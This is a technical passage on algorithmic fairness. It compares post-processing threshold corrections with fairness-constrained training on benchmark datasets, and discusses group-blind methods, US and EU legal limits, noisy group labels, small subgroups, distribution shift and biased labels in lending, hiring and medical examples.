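A small search makes fairness easier to certify but can repair very little. Changing thresholds cannot restore a feature that the score leaves out, and a Seldonian test cannot improve the candidate it tests, so the lender still depends on training for accuracy. When a score is nearly constant within each group, the sensible remedy is to train a richer score or add the constraint during training, and then correct or test the result on records not used in that training.

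## Measured comparisons of the two approaches

The counterexamples to correcting a model after training rely on models too restricted to keep the information that a fair rule requires. Experiments can test whether ordinary models trained on real records lose as much of that information.

### An early comparison on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues compared their equal opportunity correction, which sets thresholds with unlabelled data, with the constrained training of Donini and colleagues. They used five datasets: Adult, Compas, German Credit, Arrhythmia (heart conditions) and Drug (drug use). For every dataset except Adult, which has a standard test set, they averaged the results over 30 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data. All the classifiers could use group membership.

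Each cell gives the accuracy and then the gap in true positive rates on the test data. SVM stands for support vector machine, a classifier trained with the hinge loss. Donini and colleagues' method adds its constraint to an SVM.

| Data | Random forest | Corrected random forest | Corrected SVM | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.03 |
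| Compas | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.72, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.02 | 0.81, 0.01 |
| German Credit | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.77, 0.02 | 0.73, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.86, 0.29 | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.07 |

The corrected forest was two to four percentage points more accurate than constrained training on every dataset. But the forest was already four or five points more accurate than an ordinary SVM before correction. When both approaches used an SVM, constrained training was as accurate as the correction on German Credit and one or two points more accurate on the other datasets.

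With linear SVMs, which are more restricted, constrained training did better than correction by four points on Arrhythmia and three on Compas, but worse by two on Adult. In theory, correction should have more trouble with restricted models, but these differences are too small and uneven to confirm that. Correction has a clearer practical advantage, because it works with any model that produces probabilities, including random forests, which the constrained method could not easily handle.

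Chzhen and colleagues trained and corrected their models on the same records, which their theory does not cover. The gaps in the table are still valid measurements because they come from separate test data. Part of the fairness may come from tuning, because for each method Chzhen and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest gap among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

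Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes distorted many earlier comparisons. One is to compare methods built on different base models, as with the random forest above. The other is to compare a correction that closes the gap completely with a constrained model that leaves some of it open.

The running example shows the effect of the second mistake. With two thresholds, the lender makes 275 errors and has an equalized odds gap of 0.14. Closing the gap completely raises the total to 303. Suppose a constrained model makes 290 errors with a gap of 0.10. It seems to make 13 fewer errors than the correction. But if the correction may also leave a gap of 0.10, the lender only has to raise group 0's false positive rate from 30% to 34%, which increases the total from 275 errors to 283.

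Software packages usually offered only the exact correction, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program for the relaxed one. For each group, it finds a pair of true and false positive rates that the lender can reach by thresholding the score, with some randomness if necessary. The program minimizes the total error while keeping the rates of any two groups within r of each other. It usually takes a few seconds to solve.

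"Unprocessing" is a way to compare methods that use different base models. It takes the scores of a model trained for fairness and sets new thresholds for each group, purely for accuracy. This removes the effect of the constraint on the decisions and shows how accurate the underlying scores are.

For example, suppose an ordinary model A has 82% accuracy and a gap of 0.30, while a constrained model B has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, A has the more accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that A will then be at least as accurate as B once A is corrected to a gap of 0.05. If unprocessing instead raised B's accuracy to 84%, B's advantage would come from better scores, and the lender could apply the correction to B's scores.

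The hypothesis fails in a counterexample by Woodworth and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier outputs group membership and becomes useless after correction. Cruz and Hardt tested whether this happens on real data.

### Eleven thousand models

The comparison used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, with groups defined by race. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, split 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

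Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods. Four were ordinary learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The other 16 combined these with two kinds of pre-processing, two versions of the reductions approach, or FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting. They trained each method with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models per task.

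They then unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and selected the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They corrected that model for a range of permitted gaps, in steps of 0.01, and compared the corrected versions with all the original models on the test data.

On all five tasks, corrected versions of the selected model were at least as accurate as every other model with the same gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt found the same result when they repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups, and when they used a medical expenditure survey with 49,075 records. In total, they trained 11,000 models for 11 comparisons, using 20,526 hours of processor time.

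The selected model was not always an ordinary one:

| Task | Records | Source of the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting |
| Public health coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting after pre-processing |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with the reductions approach |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting after pre-processing |

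On three of the five tasks, a method designed for fairness produced the most accurate scores, so such methods may still be useful. The experiment supports only the conclusion that once a lender has the most accurate scores it can find, whichever method produced them, choosing thresholds for each group is enough to reach the best observed trade-offs.

The fairness methods may have done well for reasons unrelated to fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some benefited from more computation. The exponentiated-gradient version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. On the income task, Cruz and Hardt also found that after unprocessing, the constrained models had about the same accuracy and gaps as the unconstrained ones, so training with a constraint had changed the decisions much more than the quality of the scores.

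Their explanation for the main result is that gradient boosting probably produces scores close to η on tables of this kind. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that correcting such a score is nearly optimal. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not measure how close the scores are to η, because nobody can observe η directly.

The result also depends on being free to choose among many models. On the income and health coverage tasks, no model based on logistic regression, the most restricted of the four algorithms, came close to the best trade-offs, with or without a fairness method. A lender that must use a simple model for legal or technical reasons cannot assume that correcting it will work as well.

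### Turning a training penalty into a correction

Group thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, describe a correction that needs the group only while the lender is fitting it. It adds a second, usually much simpler model T to the original score:

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x).

The lender chooses T to minimize the average distance between the new and the original scores, plus λ times a fairness penalty. The penalty can be any that a training method would use, and a larger λ gives fairness more weight.

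For linear regression, this gives exactly the same result as training with the penalty from the start. If f_base is the least-squares fit, then any other linear predictor f satisfies, on the training data,

average (y − f)² = average (y − f_base)² + average (f − f_base)².

This holds because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the features. The first term on the right does not depend on f, so minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty is the same as minimizing the distance from f_base plus that penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a similar result for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, but not for neural networks.

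One study converted four training methods, including the reductions approach, into corrections and compared the two versions on Adult, Compas, two education datasets, and Communities and Crime, using 10 random seeds. The original model was often a three-layer neural network, while the correction, T, was only a linear function. The training methods and their corrected counterparts still had similar frontiers between accuracy and fairness for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

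The corrections were also faster. On Adult, tracing the frontier took 85 minutes with one training method and 113 with another. The corresponding corrections took 12 and 15 minutes, including the time to train the original model.

The two approaches differed more when Ţifrea and colleagues removed most of the group labels from the Adult training data. The training method they tested then overfitted its fairness penalty. Stopping training early prevented this but made predictions less accurate. The method barely beat a crude rule that gives a random share of people the favorable decision. The correction achieved similarly small gaps with much lower error, because the original model could still learn from every record.

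FRAPPÉ is more powerful than a choice of thresholds because T can use all the features. In the population where training drops the credit history, a linear T could restore it. But the final search is also larger, so a bound on the gap has to account for the complexity of T, and the class-free guarantee for group thresholds does not apply.

Like *FRAPPÉ*, *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies training techniques as a later correction and reports that the two versions match almost exactly in practice. It also bounds how much their performance can differ.

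### Group-blind decisions

Xian and Zhao compared the two approaches for classifiers that are not allowed to use group membership, so their correction has to predict it from the other features. They tested the correction on Adult, Compas, a newer census dataset called ACSIncome, and BiasBios, a collection of 393,423 short biographies. For BiasBios, they used the language model BERT to identify each person's occupation from 28 possibilities.

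The results are averages over five random seeds. On Adult and Compas, the correction methods trained the original model on 35% of the records and used another 35% to correct it. The methods that constrain training could use the full 70%, so splitting the data put the correction methods at a disadvantage.

The training methods sometimes reached higher accuracy, but in most cases they could not reduce the gap as far as the correction did, especially when there were more than two outcomes. Xian and Zhao attribute this shortfall mainly to the difficulty of optimization. The reductions approach depends on solving many weighted learning problems well. The other training method they tested trains two neural networks against each other, which makes training unstable. The correction only requires solving a linear program, which standard software can do exactly.

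These results give neither approach a general advantage. Which one is better depends on how small a gap the lender needs.

### Newer results

Recent studies have tested corrections to trained models on harder problems. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) try to satisfy four definitions of fairness at once: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity. A useful classifier usually cannot satisfy all four exactly, so they allow a gap of 0.05 in each.

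Their method finds the best combination of true and false positive rates for each group, then adjusts the thresholds and randomizes some decisions to reach those rates. They used a three-layer neural network, with 30% of the data for training, 35% for the correction and 35% for testing, and averaged the results across 50 random seeds. The table compares their method with Xian and Zhao's correction for demographic parity alone, and its last two columns give the gaps.

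| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Original | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Compas | Corrected for demographic parity | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Compas | Corrected for all four | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ACSIncome | Original | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome | Corrected for demographic parity | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| ACSIncome | Corrected for all four | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

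Enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by one percentage point but made predictive parity worse. Meeting all four fairness definitions lowered accuracy by seven points on Compas and ten on ACSIncome. Most of this loss was unavoidable when correcting these scores, because even the best correction, calculated from the test data itself, reached accuracies of only 0.62 and 0.69.

The average predictive parity gap of 0.07 exceeds the limit, but Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as met because the excess is within two standard deviations. This is a much weaker standard than (α, δ)-fairness. They compare their method only with other correction methods, so the results do not show whether constrained training would do better.

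Two other studies derive a training method and a correction from the same formula for the best fair classifier. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. Hospitals could use it to limit unfairness both across their network and within each hospital. The training method gives different weights to different mistakes, adapted to each organization, while the correction adjusts the outputs of a trained model.

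Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, develop a similar pair of group-blind methods for decisions with several outcomes. For demographic parity, the best classifier chooses the outcome i with the highest value of

ηᵢ(x) + Σₐ λᵢₐ(1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ).

Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability of outcome i, pₐ(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. If the features give no information about the group, pₐ(x) equals ωₐ and the adjustment disappears. The training version uses reductions to find a model that behaves like this formula, while the correction substitutes estimated probabilities into the formula.

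Both studies report better trade-offs than earlier methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues also prove that both of their versions approach the same optimal frontier, which may explain why it is hard to find a general winner. Under the theorem's conditions, any lasting difference between the two versions must come from limited data, restricted models or imperfect optimization.

### Benchmarks that disagree

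Ferrara repeats the common view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off because it optimizes accuracy and fairness together. At least one recent comparison supports this. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new training penalty with the equalized odds correction by Hardt and colleagues on the Adult dataset. The model trained with the penalty had an accuracy of 83.3% and a fairness gap of 0.023, compared with 80.3% and 0.021 for the corrected model. The difference in the gaps is well within the variation between runs, so the model trained with the penalty was three points more accurate at about the same level of fairness.

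However, the constrained model also ranked people much better, scoring a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the corrected model. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from the corrected model's weaker base model or from random decisions in the correction. Unprocessing the constrained model and correcting its scores would help separate these explanations.

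*Where to Intervene?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in an unusual setting, where models are trained on synthetic records generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Correcting the trained model gave significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than both pre-processing and in-processing, for demographic parity and equalized odds. It beat pre-processing in 73% of 11,088 paired comparisons, although the average improvement in the combined score for accuracy and fairness was only 0.02.

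The study represents post-processing by the better of two methods in each comparison, which favors post-processing and may explain part of this advantage. The main experiments also trained the models on synthetic data but corrected them using real data. To check whether this difference explained the result, the study ran a further test with privacy-protected calibration data, and post-processing remained reliable.

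Both approaches may also fall short of the best available trade-off. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) used each case's probability of a positive label to estimate the lowest possible error at each fairness gap. They compared this limit with two training methods, including the reductions approach, and with OxonFair, which adjusts thresholds on validation data. Averaged over five runs, all three methods had higher errors than the estimated limit on artificial data, Adult, and images labelled by many people.

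For the Adult dataset, the probabilities came from a logistic regression model, so the limit is only as reliable as that model. If the model's probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, the estimated limit is too low and every method looks worse than it is. Still, the comparison helps test whether scores from standard models are already good enough.

### What tabular benchmarks can establish

The strongest evidence for correcting a trained model comes from large tables of census data, where gradient boosting works well and there are enough records to estimate each threshold accurately. Cruz and Hardt's results make it reasonable to try correction first on similar tasks. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and Xian and Zhao's dataset of biographies is only one example of such data.

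Benchmarks cannot replace a worst-case guarantee, because the counterexamples remain valid however many benchmarks a correction passes. The 11,000 models come from only six datasets, five of which are based on the same survey. Even if the six were a random sample of all the tasks that lenders face, zero failures among them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with failures on up to 39% of tasks.

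Fairness is hard to measure on small test sets. Suppose a test set contains 100 repayers from each group, and the classifier approves exactly 80% of repayers in both populations. The measured gap between the groups' approval rates will still average about 4.5 percentage points by chance. At this scale, a difference of one or two percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one is fairer. With 10,000 repayers per group, the average gap falls to 0.45 percentage points.

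Cruz and Hardt avoided Compas and German Credit, partly for this reason. German Credit has only 1,000 records, which date from the 1970s, and its encoding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably. Compas has errors in how its data were collected, and some features reveal the outcome. Chzhen and colleagues used both datasets in their early comparison, and several later comparisons used Compas.

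Even the large benchmarks provide little evidence about small groups, because Cruz and Hardt kept only the four largest racial groups in the census tasks. Including smaller groups would barely affect overall accuracy. If a group makes up 1% of the population, getting every decision about its members wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. But under equalized odds, a score that predicts poorly for that group can force a lender to make worse decisions for everyone else, so benchmarks without small groups may understate how much fairness requirements reduce accuracy.

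Most of these studies also report average gaps rather than the 95th percentile used in FaiREE's experiments, so they do not show how often a method exceeds its limit.

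## What the guarantees require in use

The corrections that performed best on census data used a separate threshold for each racial group. A lender can apply such corrections only if it knows every applicant's group and is allowed to act on it. Constrained training can avoid this requirement by producing a model that does not take group as an input, and a correction after training can avoid it by using a predicted group for each applicant.

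### Correcting a model without looking at the group

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from the most accurate unconstrained classifier and ask which decisions to reverse. Reversing a decision costs accuracy in proportion to the model's confidence, |2η − 1|. Its effect on the fairness gap depends on the applicant's likely group. For demographic parity, if group 0 has the higher approval rate, refusing an approved applicant narrows the gap in proportion to

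f(x) = P(A = 0 | x)/P(A = 0) − P(A = 1 | x)/P(A = 1).

Approving a refused applicant changes the gap in the opposite direction from refusing an approved applicant in the same group. Chen and colleagues divide the effect on the gap by the model's confidence in its decision to get a bias score, which measures how much the gap shrinks for each unit of accuracy lost. The lender reverses every decision whose bias score is above a threshold.

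Suppose two thirds of applicants belong to group 0, and two approved applicants each have an 80% chance of belonging to it. For both, f is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. The first has η = 0.6, which gives a confidence of 0.2 and a bias score of 3. The second has η = 0.9, which gives a confidence of 0.8 and a bias score of 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the lender refuses only the first. If an applicant's features don't help predict the group, f is zero and the decision doesn't change. The method reduces to group thresholds when the features fully determine the group.

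Chen and colleagues fit the threshold on a labelled validation set that includes people's actual groups. They choose the most accurate rule whose gap on that set is within the limit, and they add no safety margin. In a simulation by Hou and Zhang with a limit of 0.08, the method's gap averaged 0.082 and had a 95th percentile of 0.157.

Hou and Zhang's own correction also works without knowing each person's group. The lender still adjusts a single number λ, but φ̂, which sets the direction and size of each person's adjustment, now depends on the predicted group. The algorithm measures the gap using the actual groups in the calibration sample, so a bad group predictor cannot make an unfair rule look fair. The fairness guarantee therefore holds for any score if α is at least twice the safety margin plus a term for the people whose adjustment is in the wrong direction.

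The margin must be wider than for group thresholds, because changing λ can add approvals in one part of a group and remove them in another. With 1,000 repayers per group and δ = 0.05, applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to the two parts separately gives a margin of 0.20, compared with 0.09 for group thresholds.

### Why group-blindness can cost so much accuracy

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, and the only useful feature is whether they live in the north or south of town. The north has 260 applicants from group 0 and 240 from group 1, and 90% of all northern applicants would repay. The south has 240 from group 0 and 260 from group 1, and 10% of all southern applicants would repay. Approving everyone in the north and no one in the south produces 100 errors and a gap of 0.04 between the groups' approval rates.

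| Largest permitted gap | Fewest errors, group-aware | Fewest errors, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 108 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 112 | 400 |
| 0 | 116 | 500 |

A group-aware lender can reduce the gap to 0.02 by refusing ten northerners from group 0. A group-blind lender has to refuse 250 northerners to reach the same gap, because refusing 25 turns away about 13 from group 0 and 12 from group 1, which barely changes the gap.

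These errors are unavoidable even if the lender knows the population exactly, so they do not count as excess risk. But a lender with a limited sample also needs a safety margin. If the limit is 0.02 and the margin is 0.01, the lender has to aim for a gap of 0.01. That adds four errors if it can use group membership and 100 if it cannot, so the group-blind excess risk is ten percentage points.

In Hou and Zhang's bound, |λ| is the weight on the fairness constraint. It can reach about 1/α for a group-blind classifier when the features contain little information about the group. When it does, |λ| times the margin is roughly a constant if the margin is about as large as α. The same is true of |λ| times the error in predicting the group if that error is about as large as α.

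Hou and Zhang prove that no method, including constrained training, can avoid this dependence on 1/α for every population. When α falls below the order of N^(−β/(2β + d)), there is a population on which any (α, δ)-fair algorithm has a constant expected excess risk. N is the number of records, d is the number of features and β is the smoothness of the function that predicts the group. With two features and β = 1, this threshold is 0.1 for 10,000 records and 0.03 for a million, ignoring constants.

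In the same example, a lender with a limit of 0.05 loses nothing by using a group-blind rule, because no rule based only on the side of town can have a gap above 0.04. The loss becomes severe when the limit is strict relative to how well the features predict the group.

Hou and Zhang found a large increase in error in a simulation with five normally distributed features. They could calculate the lowest possible error because they had generated the population themselves.

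| α | Error, group-aware | Lowest possible | Error, group-blind | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 18.3% | 16.1% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| 0.14 | 17.5% | 15.7% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 21.7% |

On the Adult dataset, both versions had an error of 15.1% at α = 0.04. One likely reason is that sex is easy to infer from Adult's features, such as whether a person is a husband or a wife.

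### What the law allows

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group. Setting different thresholds by race or sex is an obvious case of disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on these grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars lenders from taking a prohibited characteristic into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, with narrow exceptions.

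Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model's score counts as such a test, using different thresholds for groups defined by these characteristics is illegal.

New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. This reasoning seems to favour building fairness into a model over changing its results, but the case did not involve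 machine learning. The legal status of a correction based on predicted race is less clear, since a court could treat the prediction as a substitute for race.

EU data protection law restricts the collection of some data that fairness methods need. It generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the exception for correcting bias. Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, may process special categories as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective.

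The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act's data protection clause now refers to Article 4a instead of Article 10(5). The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A lender that only uses a purchased score is a deployer. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the amendment extends the legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, and lists it among the changes that affect both providers and deployers. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that this processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope.

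This exception concerns the use of data. EU equality law separately prohibits treating someone less favourably because of ethnic origin or sex, so an applicant who faces a higher threshold might still have a claim.

### When the group records are wrong

Some organizations have no reliable group records. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, point out that US credit card companies may not ask applicants about race but must still show that their decisions do not discriminate. They suggest letting people report their group with a random error of known frequency, so no single report reveals anyone's group for certain.

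Group thresholds based on such reports can leave a large gap in approval rates between the true groups. Suppose the groups are the same size and each person reports the true group with probability 75%. Let η be spread evenly between 0.3 and 1 in group 0, and between 0 and 0.7 in group 1. Thresholds of 0.575 for people who report group 0 and 0.425 for those who report group 1 approve half of each reported group, so the measured gap is zero. But they approve 66% of the true group 0 and 34% of the true group 1, a gap of 0.32.

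The problem is milder for a group-blind classifier. Mozannar and colleagues prove that such a classifier has equal rates for the reported groups exactly when it has equal rates for the true groups. However, any remaining gap is larger between the true groups than between the reported ones. In this example it is twice as large, so a measured gap of 0.05 means a real gap of 0.10.

Because the lender knows how often people misreport, it can calculate the true rates from the reported ones. Mozannar and colleagues use this calculation to adapt the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues to unreliable reports. If 25% of reports are false, for example, their bound on the measurement error is 2.25 times as wide as with accurate reports, so the lender needs about five times as many records for the same precision.

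### Small groups and their intersections

The smallest group has the least certain rates, and dividing people by several characteristics at once makes it shrink quickly. With K groups and n relevant cases in one of them, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in that group's rate by

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

Suppose a lender has 10,000 labelled calibration cases and half of each group would repay. Half of the applicants are women, 10% belong to an ethnic minority and 10% have a disability, and these characteristics are independent. With δ = 0.05, the lender gets these bounds on the true positive rate of the smallest group:

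| Characteristics | Groups | Repayers in the smallest group | Largest error in its rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 2,500 | 0.03 |
| Sex and ethnicity | 4 | 250 | 0.10 |
| Sex, ethnicity and disability | 8 | 25 | 0.34 |

To bring the last figure down to 0.10, the lender would need about 115,000 cases. It could instead check each characteristic separately, which keeps the groups large but may miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, suppose men and women from two ethnic groups make up four equally large groups. If the lender approves 80% of the men in one ethnic group and 80% of the women in the other, but 40% of everyone else, each sex and each ethnic group has an approval rate of 60%.

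### Using a calibration sample more than once

The failure probability δ applies to a single calibration. A lender that recalibrates every month on a new sample, with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit each time, has a 46% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the lender needs a δ of about 0.004 each month.

Hou and Zhang's proof assumes that the score is fixed and independent of the calibration data. If the lender retrains the model after seeing how it did on the calibration sample, the new score depends on that sample, so the proof doesn't cover reusing the sample to calibrate the new score.

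How much this matters depends on what the lender learns from each attempt. If it learns only whether each model passes, and stops at the first that does, it could have listed all the candidates in advance, so dividing δ by the number of attempts still preserves the guarantee.

But if the lender sees each gap to two decimal places, there are about 100 possible results, and each could lead it to train a different model next. After four results there are 100 million possible fifth models. With 1,000 calibration cases per group and δ = 0.05, a bound that covers them all is 0.21, compared with 0.09 for a single model. If the lender also trains on the calibration records, this count no longer applies, and the lender needs a new sample.

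### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same population as the sample. For group thresholds, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality shows that each group's score distribution in the sample is close to its distribution F_a in the population. The proof then assumes that new applicants' scores also follow F_a, and this step fails if the population changes.

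Suppose new applicants follow another distribution G_a, and let D_a be the largest difference between G_a(t) and F_a(t) at any threshold. The bound on the demographic parity gap then becomes

gap ≤ 2ε + D₀ + D₁.

More calibration data from the old population reduces ε but not D₀ or D₁. Constrained training has the same weakness, because uniform convergence relates the sample only to the population it came from.

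The lender can recalibrate for demographic parity on recent applicants straight away. Recalibrating for equal opportunity takes longer because it requires knowing who repaid, which the lender may not learn for years.

Recent research offers guarantees for specific kinds of change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider a change in the groups' shares of the population while the people within each group stay the same. If r₀ and r₁ are the approval rates and π is the share of group 1, the overall approval rate is

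r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

If a classifier approves 78% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, its overall approval rate is 67% when group 1 makes up a third of applicants and 61.5% when it makes up half. The overall rate can therefore change by at most the demographic parity gap, here 33 percentage points, which happens when the mix goes from all group 0 to all group 1.

Taturyan and colleagues aim to keep the overall rate close to a chosen target for every mix within a range. They train 30 logistic regressions on records weighted to imitate different mixes. They then solve a convex optimization problem to combine these models, usually with some additional simple ones. Their theorem bounds the rate's distance from the target for all mixes in the range at once. Keeping the rate near a target is a stronger requirement than demographic parity, which limits how much the overall rate varies but not its level.

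They trained models on California census data and tested them on 11 other states. Their method stayed closest to the target in every state, while a standard correction and the reductions approach fell below it in states with a high proportion of White residents. Their method's rate still varied somewhat because the states differ in more than their racial mix. On the Adult dataset, their method lost more accuracy than the others when it reduced the demographic parity gap to low levels.

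Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, consider the opposite case, in which people's features change but the shares of groups and outcomes do not. They calculate the worst fairness gap over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the sample, which measures how far people's features have to move to turn one population into the other. If no one's features can move by more than r, the worst gap is at most

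current gap + (share of people within r of the decision boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

If 2% of people are that close to the boundary, this adds 0.06 when the smaller group is a third of the population and 0.40 when it is 5%. Ehyaei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the worst gap calculated from the sample is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap. The amount of data needed depends on the number of model parameters, so the guarantee depends on the model class. The lender also has to decide how large a change to allow for, and cannot determine this from past data.

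Neither guarantee covers a recession that raises default rates within each group. In that case the lender needs new data.

### Labels that miss people

An equal opportunity guarantee covers people labeled positive in the records, who may not be the people the lender or hospital cares about. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a disease, but doctors diagnosed 90 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. A model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group, so the measured gap in true positive rates is zero. If it flags 20% of the undiagnosed patients, it finds 74 of the 100 sick patients in group 0 and 56 in group 1, a gap of 0.18.

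More records of the same kind would not reveal this gap. If the records miss a share u of a group's truly positive patients and label no one positive wrongly, the group's actual true positive rate can differ from the measured rate by up to u. The real gap between two groups can therefore exceed the measured one by as much as the sum of their shares, which is 0.50 here. A hospital could estimate these shares by re-examining a random sample of patients.

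Biased labels can undermine the guarantees of both constrained training and later correction if the two use the same labels. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on outcomes, but biased labels can still make the model less accurate. Ehyaei and colleagues state that their certificate assumes trustworthy labels and group records.

### Different decisions for identical applicants

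Some of these guarantees require random decisions. In the earlier example of equalized odds, the best derived rule kept each approval in group 0 with probability 79%. Two identical applicants from that group whom the model approved would therefore get different decisions about one time in three. The reductions approach and the method of Mozannar and colleagues also produce randomized classifiers.

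A lender that uses a random number in its decisions can calculate it from a permanent customer identifier, so that people can't keep reapplying until they are approved. Each person then gets a consistent answer, but two people with the same record may still get different ones. A refusal that depends on a random number is also hard to justify to the applicant, who is entitled to specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

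A classifier often does not need randomness to meet a fairness guarantee. Hou and Zhang's method produces a fixed rule, and so do group thresholds for demographic parity or equal opportunity when no scores are tied. Under equalized odds, a lender that wants fixed decisions may have to accept a small gap between the groups' error rates.

### A lender with a purchased score

A lender that buys a score from another company without access to the model cannot constrain the model's training. If the law allows a different threshold for each group, the lender can choose the thresholds using 3,500 recent applicants from each group and guarantee a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05 with 95% probability. The guarantee requires that the seller did not train the model on these applicants, and the lender has to choose the thresholds again whenever the seller updates the model.

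The accuracy guarantee is weaker. With labelled calibration data, the lender can get close to the best fair pair of thresholds for this score, but that pair may be much less accurate than the best fair classifier of any kind.

A US lender cannot use thresholds based on race or sex. It can apply one threshold to everybody and, if it has group records, measure the gap between groups on new data. If the gap is too large, changing the threshold may not narrow it enough, because both groups' approval rates move in the same direction. The lender would then need a different score or enough information about applicants to build its own model.

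### An employer that may not use the group

An employer that can use group records during development but not for hiring decisions can train a group-blind model with a fairness constraint. The training guarantee may be too loose to be useful if the model is complex, so the employer should also test the finished model on new data. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 past applicants from each group, whose records it left out of training, and finds that the selection rates differ by 0.02. With 95% probability, the true gap is at most 0.11, whatever the model. Demographic parity is convenient here because it can be measured without performance records, which the employer has only for people it hired.

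Constrained training guarantees accuracy close to that of the best fair classifier in its hypothesis class, if the algorithm solves the constrained problem. Hou and Zhang's correction can approach the accuracy of the best group-blind classifier of any kind, but only if the employer can predict both performance and group membership accurately. It also uses predicted group membership to decide whom to hire, which is legally riskier than using group records only in training.

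### A hospital with 60 positive cases in one group

A hospital wants a model to detect a disease equally well in two groups, so equal opportunity is the natural definition of fairness. The hospital has 1,000 positive cases from group 0 but only 60 from group 1. With so few cases, a fairness constraint during training guarantees very little. Even for a modest class of 2^50 classifiers, the true positive rate in group 1 could differ from its sample value by 0.57.

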